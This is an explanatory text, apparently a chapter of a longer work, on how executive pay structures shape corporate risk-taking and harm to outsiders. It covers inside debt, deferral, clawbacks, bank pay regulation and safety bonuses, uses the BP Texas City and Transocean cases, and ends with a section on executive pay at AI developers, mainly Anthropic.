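Once DuPont's executives had retired, nothing that happened to the company could reduce the pay they had already received. A company can keep an executive's pay at risk for longer by holding back a bonus for some years (deferral), recovering one already paid (a clawback), or owing her part of her pay as a debt, which she may lose if the company fails.

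### The executive as creditor

Inside debt is money a company owes its executives, such as an unsecured pension or deferred salary. Sundaram and Yermack (2007), in *Pay Me Later*, studied CEOs' pensions at 237 large American companies and found that a year's growth in the pension made up about 10% of a CEO's pay. When Jack Welch retired from General Electric, the company owed him $170 million in pension and deferred pay. Federal insurance covers only a small part of pensions like these, so an executive whose company becomes insolvent has to claim the rest as an unsecured creditor.

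Edmans and Liu (2011), in *Inside Debt*, argue that debt-like pay, or inside debt, discourages risk-shifting better than a bonus for keeping the company solvent. The bonus depends only on whether the company goes bankrupt, while inside debt also depends on how much creditors recover if it does. As Edmans told Knowledge at Wharton, an executive loses the bonus whether bondholders get back 80 cents on the dollar or 10.

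The table compares these forms of pay at two companies that each owe 80. The healthy company, from the earlier risk-shifting example, has assets of 100 and can take a gamble that turns them into 140 or 40 with equal chances. The failing company has assets of 60. Its managers can wind it up now or take a gamble with a 20% chance of raising the assets to 120 and an 80% chance of reducing them to 10. The figures for gambles are averages.

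| | Healthy company, no gamble | Healthy company, gamble | Failing company, wound up | Failing company, gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creditors | 80 | 60 | 60 | 24 |
| Shareholders | 20 | 30 | 0 | 8 |
| Executive with 1% of the shares | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Executive with 1% of the shares and a solvency bonus of 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Executive with 1% of the shares and 1% of the debt | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

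The solvency bonus is enough to make the executive refuse the gamble at the healthy company, but it gives her more reason to gamble at the failing one, where a successful gamble is now her only way to collect the bonus. An executive who holds debt would rather wind the company up and recover 0.60 than risk being left with only 0.10.

Sundaram and Yermack's 2005 working paper shows how much debt she needs to hold. If she owns a fraction *α* of the shares and *β* of the debt, her holdings are worth

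*βV* + (*α* − *β*)*C*,

where *V* is the value of the company's assets and *C* the value of all its shares. She owns a slice *β* of the whole company, in other words, plus or minus some extra shares. If the two fractions are equal, she gains nothing from moving value from lenders to shareholders. In the earlier example of a company that owes 100 in five years, a one-percentage-point rise in volatility moves 0.71 from lenders to shareholders. An executive with 1% of the shares and 1% of the debt gains 0.0071 and loses the same amount. If she holds 2% of the debt, she loses 0.0071 overall, and has a reason to be too cautious.

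Jensen and Meckling noticed in 1976 that a manager who held equal fractions of the company's debt and equity would have no motive for risk-shifting. Edmans and Liu show that equal fractions are usually a mistake, because shares reward hard work more than debt does. In a City A.M. column, *Pay bosses in debt*, Edmans suggests that the CEO of a company financed with 60% equity and 40% debt might best hold 80% equity and 20% debt. A larger share of debt makes sense if bankruptcy is likely, or if the CEO's work would raise what creditors recover.

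A mixture of shares and debt also adjusts itself to some extent. When a company gets into trouble, its shares lose value faster than its debt does, so debt becomes most of what the executive has left to protect.

Shareholders may agree to pay a CEO this way because lenders who trust her will charge the company less, but shareholders get this benefit only from creditors who set a price.

### CEOs with large pensions

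Sundaram and Yermack measured risk by distance to default, the number of standard deviations a company's assets would have to fall before it defaulted. In their data from 1996 to 2002, the average distance was about three. It was 0.3–0.4 higher in the roughly 13% of cases where a CEO's ratio of pension to shares and options exceeded the company's ratio of debt to equity.

Part of that difference may come from comparing the CEO's ratio with the company's, because a company with little debt is both further from default and more likely to have a CEO whose ratio exceeds its own. The researchers controlled for debt using accounting values, which may not fully correct for this. When they used the CEO's ratio alone, an increase of 1 went with an increase of about 0.14 in distance to default. The median CEO's ratio was only 0.07, so ordinary pensions would make very little difference.

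A change in disclosure rules provided a cleaner test of what investors believe. Until 2007, American companies revealed so little about pensions and deferred pay that investors could hardly estimate them. *Investor Reactions to CEOs' Inside Debt Incentives* (Wei and Yermack, 2011) examines what happened when companies first published the figures. The 2010 version covers 244 companies with 1,010 bonds. When a CEO turned out to have a lot of this inside debt, the company's bonds rose in price, its shares fell, and both became less volatile.

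Investors evidently expected CEOs with large inside debt to be careful, and expected some of that care to be wasteful, since the combined value of the shares and bonds fell when inside debt was large. At 29% of the companies, the CEO's ratio of debt to equity was higher than the company's, and the theory predicts excessive caution in that case. But prices reflect what investors expect, and investors can be wrong about how a CEO will behave.

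Cassell, Huang and colleagues found in *CEO Inside Debt Holdings and the Riskiness of Firm Investment* that companies whose CEOs held more inside debt went on to have less volatile shares, less borrowing and more assets that they could sell quickly. They were also more diversified and spent less on research. Lenders would welcome all of this, but patients waiting for a new drug might not welcome the lower research spending.

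The objection to the research on options applies here too. An old manufacturer with steady profits is more likely to have a generous pension scheme than a young software company, and it would probably be safer whatever it paid its CEO. Lenders, at least, seem to think the pay matters. *CEO inside debt and convertible bonds* cites research showing that companies whose CEOs hold more inside debt pay lower interest on loans and accept fewer covenants.

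Banks give the most relevant evidence because creditors provide so much of their funding. *Inside Debt and Bank Risk* (Van Bekkum, 2016) followed 319 American banks whose CEO or chief financial officer held inside debt at the end of 2006. From July 2007 to March 2009, banks whose executives held more inside debt lost less of their market value and were less likely to come close to failure. They had fewer bad property loans, borrowed less short-term money from the markets, and did more traditional banking. They had also gained less before the crisis, which is consistent with having taken fewer risks.

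Fahlenbrach and Stulz had found that CEOs with more at stake in their banks' shares did no better in the same crisis. Together, the two results fit the view that it matters whether executives hold shares or debt-like claims on the bank. But boards chose both the pay and the business, and a bank with a traditional business may also offer traditional pensions, so the pensions may not explain the lower risk. Van Bekkum tried to correct for this with statistical methods that assume certain factors influence pay but not risk. He does not claim that less risk was better for society.

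Executives can weaken these incentives. Some take their pension as a lump sum when they retire, so it no longer depends on the company's survival. About 15% of the companies in Sundaram and Yermack's data had put money aside for executives' pensions, mostly in trusts that creditors could reach in a bankruptcy. A few companies used trusts that creditors couldn't reach. The CEOs of Delta Air Lines and of American Airlines' parent company lost their jobs in 2003–4 after disclosing that they had set up such trusts for themselves and other managers.

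Deferred pay can also change after it is granted, because many companies let managers choose how to invest it and switch investments often. In *Abandon ship*, Cambrea, Colonnello and colleagues argue that managers have a reason to loosen the link between their deferred pay and the company's shares in bad times. They found that some managers at American companies do this, and that those who do it take more risk. A contract that looks prudent when the board signs it may therefore give lenders less protection in the bad years for which they wanted it.

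### Pay tied to the price of debt

A pension gives an executive a reason to avoid bankruptcy, but she loses none of it on the day she takes a dangerous risk. In *Executive Compensation and Risk Taking*, Bolton, Mehran and Shapiro (2015) propose basing a banker's pay partly on the price of credit default swaps, contracts that insure a lender against a borrower's default. The price rises when investors think default has become more likely or would cost them more.

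When investors learn that the healthy company in the table has taken the gamble, they expect its lenders to lose 20 of their 80 on average. The fair price of insuring the debt over that period therefore rises from zero to 25% of the amount insured. An executive with 1% of the shares gains 0.10 from the gamble. A contract that cut her pay by 0.01 for each percentage point rise in the insurance price would cost her 0.25, before anyone knew whether the gamble had succeeded.

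Bolton and his co-authors don't expect shareholders to voluntarily tie a CEO's pay to the price of insuring the bank's debt. Insured depositors won't accept a lower interest rate just because the CEO has become more careful, and other lenders may not notice the change. Shareholders would then give up the profits from risk-shifting and get little in return, so a regulator would probably have to require it. The price of the insurance also has to reflect the bank's risk. If investors expect a government rescue, they won't charge much more to insure a reckless bank's debt, and its CEO's pay will hardly change.

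Tung's *Bonding Bankers* suggests paying bankers partly in their own bank's subordinated bonds, which the bank repays only after its depositors. These bondholders have no government insurance and can't withdraw their money on demand, so their bonds fall in price when the bank starts to look risky. Regulators could also watch that price.

Some companies have tied bonuses to their debt. After its government rescue, the insurer AIG paid bonuses in units that took 80% of their value from its junior debt and 20% from its shares, according to Knowledge at Wharton. City A.M. reports that UBS and Credit Suisse began paying bonuses in bonds that convert into other claims if the bank gets into trouble. Companies can clearly write such contracts, but without a comparison group, these cases don't show whether the contracts changed anyone's decisions.

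### What this does for outsiders

Once a court awards damages to accident victims, they become creditors of the company too. Inside debt may therefore protect outsiders, but only if their claims are large enough to threaten the company's solvency.

The launch meets that condition. Suppose the company owes its CEO deferred pay of 2 and she owns 1% of the shares. She has 2.98 without the launch and 3.18 if it succeeds. If it fails, the victims claim 500 and she claims 2 from a company with assets of 100, so each recovers about 20% of their claim and she is left with 0.40. Launching gives her 2.90 on average, less than 2.98, so she refuses even if she cares only about the average. If she had an extra 2% of the shares instead of the deferred pay, she would accept.

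Her incentive is much less sensitive to the size of a very large disaster. She would recover 1.79 of her deferred pay if the harm were 110, 0.40 if it were 500, and 0.04 if it were 5,000. After a failure, an increase in harm from 500 to 5,000 costs her only another 0.36, although it costs outsiders another 4,500. The advantage Edmans and Liu identify for debt-like pay over a solvency bonus mostly disappears when the harm is many times the company's assets.

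Inside debt would have given DuPont's executives little reason to reduce C8 pollution. DuPont stayed solvent, so their pensions were safe whether or not the company installed the incinerator. Inside debt also has little effect whenever victims can't prove who harmed them or find out too late to sue, because the company then owes them nothing and the executive's own claim is unaffected.

The shareholders in the launch would not choose to pay their CEO this way either, since they would give up their expected gain and have no lenders to reward them with a lower interest rate. Inside debt may still benefit outsiders indirectly. *CEO inside debt and convertible bonds* cites research showing that companies whose CEOs hold more of it tend to borrow less, and that banks whose CEOs do are more likely to cut dividends and other payouts to shareholders. Both leave more money in the company for anyone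 who later wins damages.

### How long should a company wait?

A company can defer a bonus and cancel it if losses appear, even losses too small to threaten bankruptcy. Waiting gives the company time to see how decisions turn out, since many bad ones look fine for the first year or two.

*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) studies how long a bank should wait before paying executives and what happens when a regulator makes it wait longer. Executives value money less the later they get it, so a bank that delays pay has to promise more.

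A simplified example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose a manager can neglect her checks and avoid effort that she values at $100,000. Neglecting them has a 30% chance of causing a loss, which may take years to discover. She forfeits her bonus if the loss is discovered before the bonus is paid, and she values $1.10 next year the same as $1 now. The table shows the smallest bonus that makes her do the checks.

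| Bonus paid after | Chance that neglect has caused a visible loss | Smallest bonus that works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | $2,200,000 |
| 3 years | 20% | $666,000 |
| 5 years | 28% | $575,000 |
| 10 years | 30% | $865,000 |

After one year, the company knows so little that only a huge bonus would make her careful. By the fifth year it knows nearly everything it will ever know, so waiting longer adds cost but little information. If the company wanted her to be careful at all, it would choose the fifth year from these four dates.

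Whether a company wants to pay a manager to be careful depends on who bears the loss. Suppose the loss would be $10 million but shareholders would bear only $2 million of it. A 30% chance of losing $2 million is worth $600,000 to them, so they will pay a $575,000 bonus to prevent it. If a regulator requires the bonus to be deferred for ten years, it would have to be $865,000. The company would then do better to pay the manager a plain salary, which would remove her only reason to be careful. Hoffmann and his co-authors find in general that very strict deferral requirements backfire.

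Moderate deferral requirements can help, most reliably when managers have good offers elsewhere. Suppose a rival offers a manager pay worth $400,000, and her company's shareholders bear so little of the loss that they would rather match the offer with immediate cash. If a regulator makes them defer the pay for five years, then to keep her they have to promise $644,000, which she values at $400,000 today. Neglect would then give her a 28% chance of losing the deferred pay, an expected loss of $112,000 in today's value, which is more than the $100,000 she saves through neglect.

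This works only if the company can't avoid the rule. If the rule covers bonuses but not salaries, the company can instead offer an executive $400,000 in salary, which she keeps whatever happens. Mandatory deferral is therefore least effective at companies whose shareholders have the least interest in preventing the loss, unless the regulator also controls the rest of the pay package. Even then, a bonus deferred in shares and conditional only on staying employed will follow the shareholders' interests, so the company has to be willing to cancel it when third parties suffer the losses.

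Changing jobs is another way to avoid bearing losses. Sepe and Whitehead (2015), in *Paying for Risk*, point out that banks compete for traders based on recent profits, which a new employer can see before anyone can see the risks behind them. A trader can collect a bonus and move to another bank before the losses appear. Bruno Iksil, the JPMorgan trader nicknamed the London Whale, received $7.32 million in 2010 and $6.76 million in 2011, and his positions lost up to $6.2 billion in 2012.

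A bank that defers more than its rivals may simply lose its best traders, so no single bank can solve the problem. Sepe and Whitehead propose a compulsory gap between jobs for some staff. They would also stop new employers from compensating people for losses connected with their old work. (They are writing mainly about employees below the top level, who they argue did more than executives to determine how much risk banks took before 2007.)

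### Taking money back

A clawback has to recover money the executive may already have spent on taxes, a house or a divorce. She can be judgment-proof just as a company can, and even if she isn't, the board may not want to sue a former colleague. Deferral avoids these difficulties because the company still has the money. But a clawback lets the company pay her sooner, so it doesn't have to raise her pay to make up for a delay.

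*Clawback Provisions and Firm Risk* (Babenko, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) examined American companies that had written clawbacks into executives' contracts. It linked the provisions to lower risk and more cautious investment and financing. That is encouraging, but the clawbacks may not have caused the change. Boards chose to adopt them, and a board that has just become worried about risk may both adopt a clawback and tell the CEO to be careful. It is also hard to know how much of the effect would carry over to harm to outsiders, since the study measured the company's own risk.

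Pay features meant to limit risk did not prevent the American bank failures of early 2023. *Bank Regulation* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, compared three of the failed banks with eight similar ones. All eleven had such features, in line with federal guidelines. Incentive pay made up a median of 86% of executives' pay at the failed banks and 83% at the others. From January 2021 to March 2023, the failed banks' top executives received shares worth about $130 million and disposed of about $214 million worth, and one bank paid bonuses on the day it failed.

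The similarity suggests that pay does not explain why these three banks failed and the others survived. Pay could still have been harmful, because all eleven banks could have been taking too much risk and only three were unlucky. The share sales also show that a safeguard on future pay has no effect on shares the executive has already sold.

### The rules in 2026

Rule 10D-1, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in October 2022, requires American listed companies that correct their past accounts to recover any extra pay executives received because of the error, going back three financial years. An executive who received a $1 million bonus for meeting a profit target, but would have received $700,000 on the correct figures, must repay $300,000. She owes it even if nobody was at fault, and the company may not insure her against the loss.

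Rule 10D-1 covers pay that depends on financial results, including the share price. It doesn't cover options or RSUs that an executive receives just for staying in her job. More importantly for third parties, harm doesn't trigger it. If a company's product kills people but its accounts were right, the rule doesn't require the company to claw back any pay. It wouldn't have required DuPont's executives to return any of theirs.

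Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American law passed after the financial crisis, was supposed to go further at banks and other financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. It required six agencies to prohibit incentive pay that encourages inappropriate risks by being excessive, or that "could lead to a material financial loss to the institution", as McGuireWoods' *(Some) Banking Agencies Repropose Dodd-Frank 956 Incentive Compensation Rules* (2024) puts it. Even this wording concerns the institution's loss, though taxpayers and depositors benefit because their losses usually begin with the bank's.

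Congress gave regulators until April 2011 to write rules on incentive pay at financial institutions, and they missed the deadline. They proposed a rule that year and a revised one in 2016. The revised proposal, *Incentive-Based Compensation Arrangements* (SEC, 2016), would have made top executives at the largest institutions wait four years for 60% of their yearly incentive pay, with a clawback for at least seven years after that. Banking and housing regulators revived the proposal in May 2024, but the Federal Reserve and the SEC did not join them. ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported that the FDIC chairman thought it could not advance unless all the agencies signed.

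*Reg Flex Agenda* (2025) notes that the SEC moved the rule to its long-term agenda in 2025. GAO asked all six agencies to finish the rule. The SEC replied in December 2025 that it could not act alone and that no further action was required of it, and in March 2026 the Federal Reserve said it had no updates to report. The agencies disagree about whether to set general principles or specific limits, which may be a sincere disagreement as well as a convenient reason for delay.

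The UK and the EU have had binding rules for years, covering senior bankers and other staff who could put a bank in danger.

| | Pay held back | Pay taken back | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 10D-1 | None | Excess pay from the three years before an accounting correction | In force |
| Section 956, 2016 draft | 60% of yearly incentive pay for four years, for top executives of the largest institutions | For at least seven years after payment, mainly for misconduct | Unfinished |
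| UK bank rules | 40–60% of larger bonuses, for at least four years | For at least seven years after the award, for misconduct or serious failures of risk management | In force, eased in 2025 |
| EU bank rules | 40–60% of the bonus, for four or five years | Up to the whole bonus, on criteria that each bank sets | In force, with a bonus cap |

The EU also wants banks to pay at least half of a bonus in shares or similar instruments, which can include bonds that lose their value if the bank gets into trouble. Such bonds add a little inside debt to executives' pay. In the UK, senior managers used to wait at least seven years for the last part of a bonus, but regulators cut the minimum to four years in October 2025 and allowed payments to start after one year.

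In Hoffmann and his co-authors' model, the right deferral period depends on how soon bad decisions come to light, so the model doesn't show that seven years was right and four is wrong. A bad property loan may be discovered within a few years, but pollution takes longer. If these bank rules had covered chemical companies in 1984, DuPont would have released that year's bonuses by the early 1990s at the latest, more than a decade before it first paid its neighbours.

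### The bonus cap

The EU has limited the size of bankers' bonuses as well as their timing. From 2014, a bonus could be no larger than the banker's fixed pay, or up to twice that pay if shareholders agreed. The cap was meant to discourage gambling by reducing what bankers could gain from a big success.

Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2023), in *Compensation Regulation in Banking*, found that banks made up for the bonus cap by raising executives' fixed pay. More executives left than before, but the increase came from CEOs of banks that were doing badly, so it wasn't the loss of talent the industry had predicted. They found no fall in bank risk, although they describe this evidence as only suggestive. Banks were also adapting to new capital rules at the time, which makes the cap's effect hard to isolate.

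Suppose a banker earns a salary of $1 million and a bonus of $4 million in a good year. If her bonus is capped at twice her salary, the bank can still pay her $5 million by raising the salary to $1.67 million and reducing the bonus to $3.33 million. In a bad year with no bonus, she now gets $1.67 million instead of $1 million. The cap has reduced her reward for success but increased the pay she keeps even if the bank loses money. That may make her more willing to take risks, just as savings made the CEO willing to approve the launch.

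The UK inherited the bonus cap from the EU and dropped it in October 2023. Regulators said the cap had raised fixed pay, which a bank can't reduce when it makes a loss, and had left less bonus pay that could be deferred or clawed back. They also thought the cap made it harder for London to hire bankers from New York and other places without one.

The argument about fixed pay is persuasive up to a point. In the example, removing the cap could put $4 million of the banker's pay at risk instead of $3.33 million. But this works only if the bank holds that money back long enough to learn what the banker did, and two years later the same regulators cut the deferral period for senior managers by almost half.

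## Does tying bonuses to safety make companies safer?

Deferral and clawbacks reduce an executive's pay only after a loss appears. A company can also reward safety directly, by paying part of the annual bonus for meeting a target such as a lower injury rate. Unlike inside debt, such a bonus can cover harms far too small to threaten the company's solvency. But the board has to find something it can measure, and executives will concentrate on whatever it picks.

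### Tasks that nobody measures

Many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure output well and their workers would respond strongly to a bonus. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why. Most jobs include several tasks, and a strong reward for a task the employer can measure draws effort away from tasks it can't.

Suppose a plant manager can spend her time preventing minor injuries or maintaining the valves that prevent an explosion. Head office can count the injuries but can't judge the maintenance. On average, an hour spent on minor injuries prevents $500 of harm, and an hour on the valves prevents $2,000. On a plain salary, she is conscientious enough to spend 50 hours a month on each. The company then offers her a bonus for reducing minor injuries. She now spends 120 hours a month on minor injuries and none on the valves.

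| | Hours on minor injuries | Hours on valves | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary only | 50 | 50 | $125,000 |
| Injury bonus | 120 | 0 | $60,000 |

The manager now prevents less than half as much harm as before, although the bonus looks like a success because the injury figures improve and she works longer hours. A real manager probably would not abandon the valves completely, but even slight neglect could do a great deal of damage.

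Holmstrom and Milgrom also work out how large the bonus should be. If the employer can measure only task 1, the best bonus per unit of measured performance is

*α* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / [1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)].

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ show how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as she does more of it, and *C*₁₂ shows how quickly each becomes more burdensome as she does more of the other. *r* is her dislike of risk, and *σ*² is the noise in the measure.

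Suppose risk and noise don't matter, and an extra hour on injuries adds half as much to the burden of valve work as an extra hour on the valves would. The best bonus is then 500 − 0.5 × 2,000 = −500, so the company should offer no injury bonus. But preventing injuries might instead make valve work easier, for instance if tidying the walkways makes a leak easier to spot. In that case *C*₁₂ is negative, and the bonus should be larger than it would be for injuries alone. The case against injury bonuses therefore depends on whether preventing minor injuries takes time and money away from preventing disasters.

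### Rare disasters leave little to count

Investigators of industrial accidents distinguish personal safety (slips, falls and dropped objects) from process safety (fires, explosions and toxic releases). A large company has enough minor injuries to count every year but may go decades without an explosion.

Suppose that neglecting the valves raises the yearly chance of an explosion from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. The plant would still have about a 97.5% chance of getting through five years without an explosion, compared with 99.5% if the manager maintained the valves. A board that looks only at the plant's record can therefore almost never tell whether the manager is maintaining them.

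Cancelling her bonus after an explosion doesn't help much either. Neglecting the valves raises the annual chance of an explosion by only 0.4 percentage points, so if she stands to lose $1 million, neglect costs her an average of $4,000 a year. To give her a stronger reason to maintain the valves, the company has to measure the maintenance directly.

### Texas City

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Cost measures determined 50% of bonuses at the refinery and safety only 10%, according to the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents. In 2003–4, the only safety measure was the recordable injury rate, which leaves out deaths.

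In July 2004, the refinery's managers reported their "best ever" injury rate to BP's head of refining. Three people died there that year in three major accidents. Leaks of oil, gas or chemicals from equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP's safety chief for refining told investigators that senior executives had considered intervening further at Texas City, but did not because the injury rate had improved. Both the plant's managers and the executives supervising them had wrongly taken the injury rate as a sign that the plant was getting safer.

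The refinery also tracked whether staff completed the repairs and other actions needed to prevent fires and explosions. In 2002, they completed 95% of these. BP removed this measure from the bonus formula in 2003, and by 2004 the figure had fallen to 79%. The refinery's process-safety manager said the decline began when BP removed the measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts such a decline, but this is one manager's account of one refinery that was also under pressure to cut spending.

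That pressure makes it hard to blame the injury target for the explosion. Half the bonus depended on costs, so managers would have had a reason to postpone maintenance even without an injury target. Consultants who surveyed the refinery shortly before the explosion reported that managers paid closer attention to injuries because these counted while they were still in charge, while the results of neglected equipment might not appear until someone else was. An independent panel later concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety, CBS News reported.

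### Transocean's bonus for 2010

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a Transocean rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016) found that executives were touring the rig at the time, partly to celebrate its excellent injury rate.

Transocean's *Form 10-K/A*, an amended annual report, shows how the board calculated that year's executive bonuses. The company added detail about the safety component after questions from the SEC, as it acknowledged in a letter to the regulator (Transocean, 2011). The table shows what each measure contributed, as a rounded percentage of the target bonus.

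| Measure | Weight | Under the formula | After the directors' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury rate | 12.5% | 12% | 0% |
| Potential severity of incidents | 12.5% | 17% | 17% |
| Cash flow | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| New rigs | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| New business software | 15% | 28% | 28% |
| Total | 100% | 57% | 45% |

The injury rate of 0.74 per 200,000 hours worked missed the target of 0.73. That rate represents about 150 cases across the fleet. If injuries happen independently, chance would typically move the count by about 12 a year, or 8%. The target required only a 5% improvement on the year before, so the company could easily have met or missed it by luck.

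The severity measure scored each incident by what it could have caused, from 1 for minor first aid to 30 for a death. Rig or site managers proposed each score, and the company reviewed it. The year's scores totaled 7,133. If Transocean scored its nine employees' deaths separately, they accounted for only 270 of that.

Without those nine deaths, both safety measures would have been somewhat better, and executives would have received an extra 5–6% of their target bonus under the formula. For Steven Newman, the chief executive, that is less than $50,000. Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011) put his total pay for the year at $5.8 million, including a bonus of $374,062.

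The directors cut the payout for the injury rate to zero because of the deaths, on Newman's own recommendation. The year before, in 2009, Transocean had its lowest injury rate ever, but four employees died on its rigs, so the directors cancelled the executives' entire bonus. Losing a year's bonus evidently did not prevent the next disaster, though we can't tell from one case whether it made a disaster less likely.

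Dittrick reports in *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses* that Transocean called 2010 its "best year in safety performance" and that, after widespread criticism, its senior executives said they would give their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

Executives probably lost far more on their shares and options. The options they received in February 2010 had an exercise price of $83.32, and by the end of June the share price was $46.33. But in November, the directors gave three of Newman's colleagues share awards with a combined target value of $2 million to keep them at the company. Awards like these can offset part of executives' losses from a disaster, even when the bonus formula works as intended.

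Newman had already told colleagues in September 2009 that the company's supposed early warnings were "all just different incident metrics" and had nothing to do with preventing accidents. A better warning came on 8 March 2010, when fluid flowed unexpectedly into the well that later blew out. The crew took about 30 minutes to notice, and 35 barrels entered in that time, although Transocean's crews usually caught such flows before they reached 20. Nobody was hurt, so the incident did not affect the injury rate. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board lists the number of such flows and how quickly crews respond among the process safety measures companies could use.

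### Environmental and social targets

Statistical studies cover many more companies, but mostly examine broader targets than safety. Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019), in *Corporate governance and the rise of integrating corporate social responsibility criteria*, studied companies that tied part of executives' pay to social and environmental goals. After adopting these goals, the companies performed better on social and environmental measures, took a longer-term view and became more valuable. An earlier summary by Hong, Flammer and Minor (2017) also reports lower emissions and more green inventions.

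*Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* (Cohen, Kadach and colleagues, 2022) studied companies in many countries. It also found improvements in important environmental, social and governance (ESG) outcomes after companies tied executive pay to ESG measures, but not in financial performance. Companies were more likely to adopt such pay under pressure from institutional investors. A companion article, *Executive Compensation and ESG Performance*, argues from the same evidence that these schemes are more than window-dressing.

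Outcomes improved in all the studies but, as with clawbacks, it is less clear that pay was responsible. A board under pressure to cut emissions may order new factory filters at the same time as it changes the CEO's bonus. The results are also weak evidence about disasters, which, unlike emissions and minor injuries, are too rare for a company to measure every year.

Bebchuk and Tallarita are much more sceptical. In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022), they reviewed the pay disclosures of America's 100 largest listed companies. They found that ESG targets usually carried little weight and covered only a few groups, and only a few of those groups' interests. Outsiders could rarely check whether executives had earned their ESG bonuses. Using Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, they argue that rewarding such narrow goals could leave workers, customers and neighbours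 worse off overall.

Later research supports part of this criticism. In *ESG Overperformance?* (2024), Badawi and Bartlett found that about 2% of the large American companies they studied missed all their ESG targets, while about 22% missed all their financial ones. Easy targets seem a more likely explanation for so large a gap than executives being better at meeting ESG goals. In *All Hat and No Cattle?* (2024), a study of European companies, Efing and co-authors found that most ESG measures left a lot to directors' discretion and had too little weight to matter much.

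This suggests that outsiders can learn very little just from seeing a safety target in a company's pay report. Flammer and Cohen's findings could still hold, since a minority of demanding schemes could produce an average improvement.

### Boeing and Microsoft

After a panel blew out of a 737 Max 9 in flight in January 2024, Boeing announced that safety and quality would determine 60% of the annual bonus in its commercial aircraft business, an unusually large share. Financial results had previously determined 75%. A committee of directors decides what executives receive.

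The weight on safety and quality looks much smaller as a share of total pay. David Calhoun, then Boeing's chief executive, received about $33 million for 2023, most of it in shares, after declining a bonus of nearly $3 million. If safety and quality had determined 60% of that bonus, they would have accounted for about 5% of his pay. The change could matter more to factory managers, who receive fewer shares and have more direct control over the work.

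The measures Boeing chooses are just as important. The safety plan it gave the American aviation regulator in May 2024 tracks hours of rework and shortages of parts, among other things. Such measures can reveal trouble in a factory long before an aircraft crashes, and Boeing can't improve them by reducing minor injuries. But a manager could reduce the hours of rework by leaving defects unrepaired, so someone has to inspect the aircraft too.

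After state-backed hackers broke into customers' email accounts in 2023, Microsoft tied senior leaders' bonuses to security. From July 2024, it based a third of the individual-performance part of each bonus on cybersecurity. Directors judge each executive's contribution instead of applying a formula. This lets them reward work that statistics don't measure, such as delaying a product to fix a flaw, but outsiders have little way of checking their judgement.

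For the year before the new rule took effect, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the directors to reduce his bonus because of the security failures. They cut it from about $10.7 million to $5.2 million, but his total pay rose to $79.1 million. Even a third of the full bonus would have been less than 5% of that total, and the new rule applies to only part of the bonus.

### What better schemes have in common

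Results are most encouraging for outcomes that a company can measure regularly, such as emissions. For rare disasters, the nearest equivalent is to measure the work that prevents them, as Texas City did while completed repairs still counted towards the bonus. No study cited here compares how often disasters happen under different bonus schemes, so the case for measuring prevention rests on theory and accident investigations.

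Even these measures can fail if the company counts activity without checking its quality. Transocean required everyone on its rigs to hand in a card each day describing safe or unsafe behaviour they had seen. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon told investigators that safety meetings focused on the number of cards rather than their contents. Some were reluctant to report problems because they feared that they or their colleagues would be punished. A bonus for handing in more cards would have raised the count without making the rig safer.

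The size of the safety bonus matters less than how it compares with the rest of the executive's pay. If she earns $100,000 for completing repairs but $500,000 for cutting costs, she may still postpone the repairs. The company could raise the safety bonus, or it could shrink the cost-cutting bonus, which reduces the temptation to postpone repairs without requiring anyone to measure safety precisely.

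A company can also assign safety and production to different people. It can pay some engineers a salary to look after process safety and give them enough authority to resist managers with output and cost targets. Amoco, which owned the Texas City refinery before merging with BP, had a central process-safety group that reported to a senior vice president. BP broke up the group after the merger, which saved money but left process-safety staff without direct access to the executives in charge of refining.

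## How are the leaders of AI developers paid?

How much a safety bonus influences an executive depends on what else the executive stands to gain, and at AI developers most of that comes from shares. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the clearest example because it had to disclose its executives' pay and holdings before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Investors paid $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO* (2026) put the value at $2.01 trillion when trading began.

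### Pay at Anthropic

The table shows what Anthropic paid its top three executives in 2025, in millions of dollars. The figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which summarises the company's prospectus.

| | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Daniela Amodei, president | Krishna Rao, chief financial officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| RSUs | 9.26 | 9.26 | 0 |
| Options | 4.03 | 4.03 | 0 |
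| Security, share buyback and other items | 4.01 | 2.46 | 0.01 |
| Total | 17.96 | 16.41 | 0.72 |

Salaries have since risen to $1.38 million for each of the Amodeis and $1.25 million for Rao. None of this pay is unusual for a large American company. The average S&P 500 chief executive received $22.8 million in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*.

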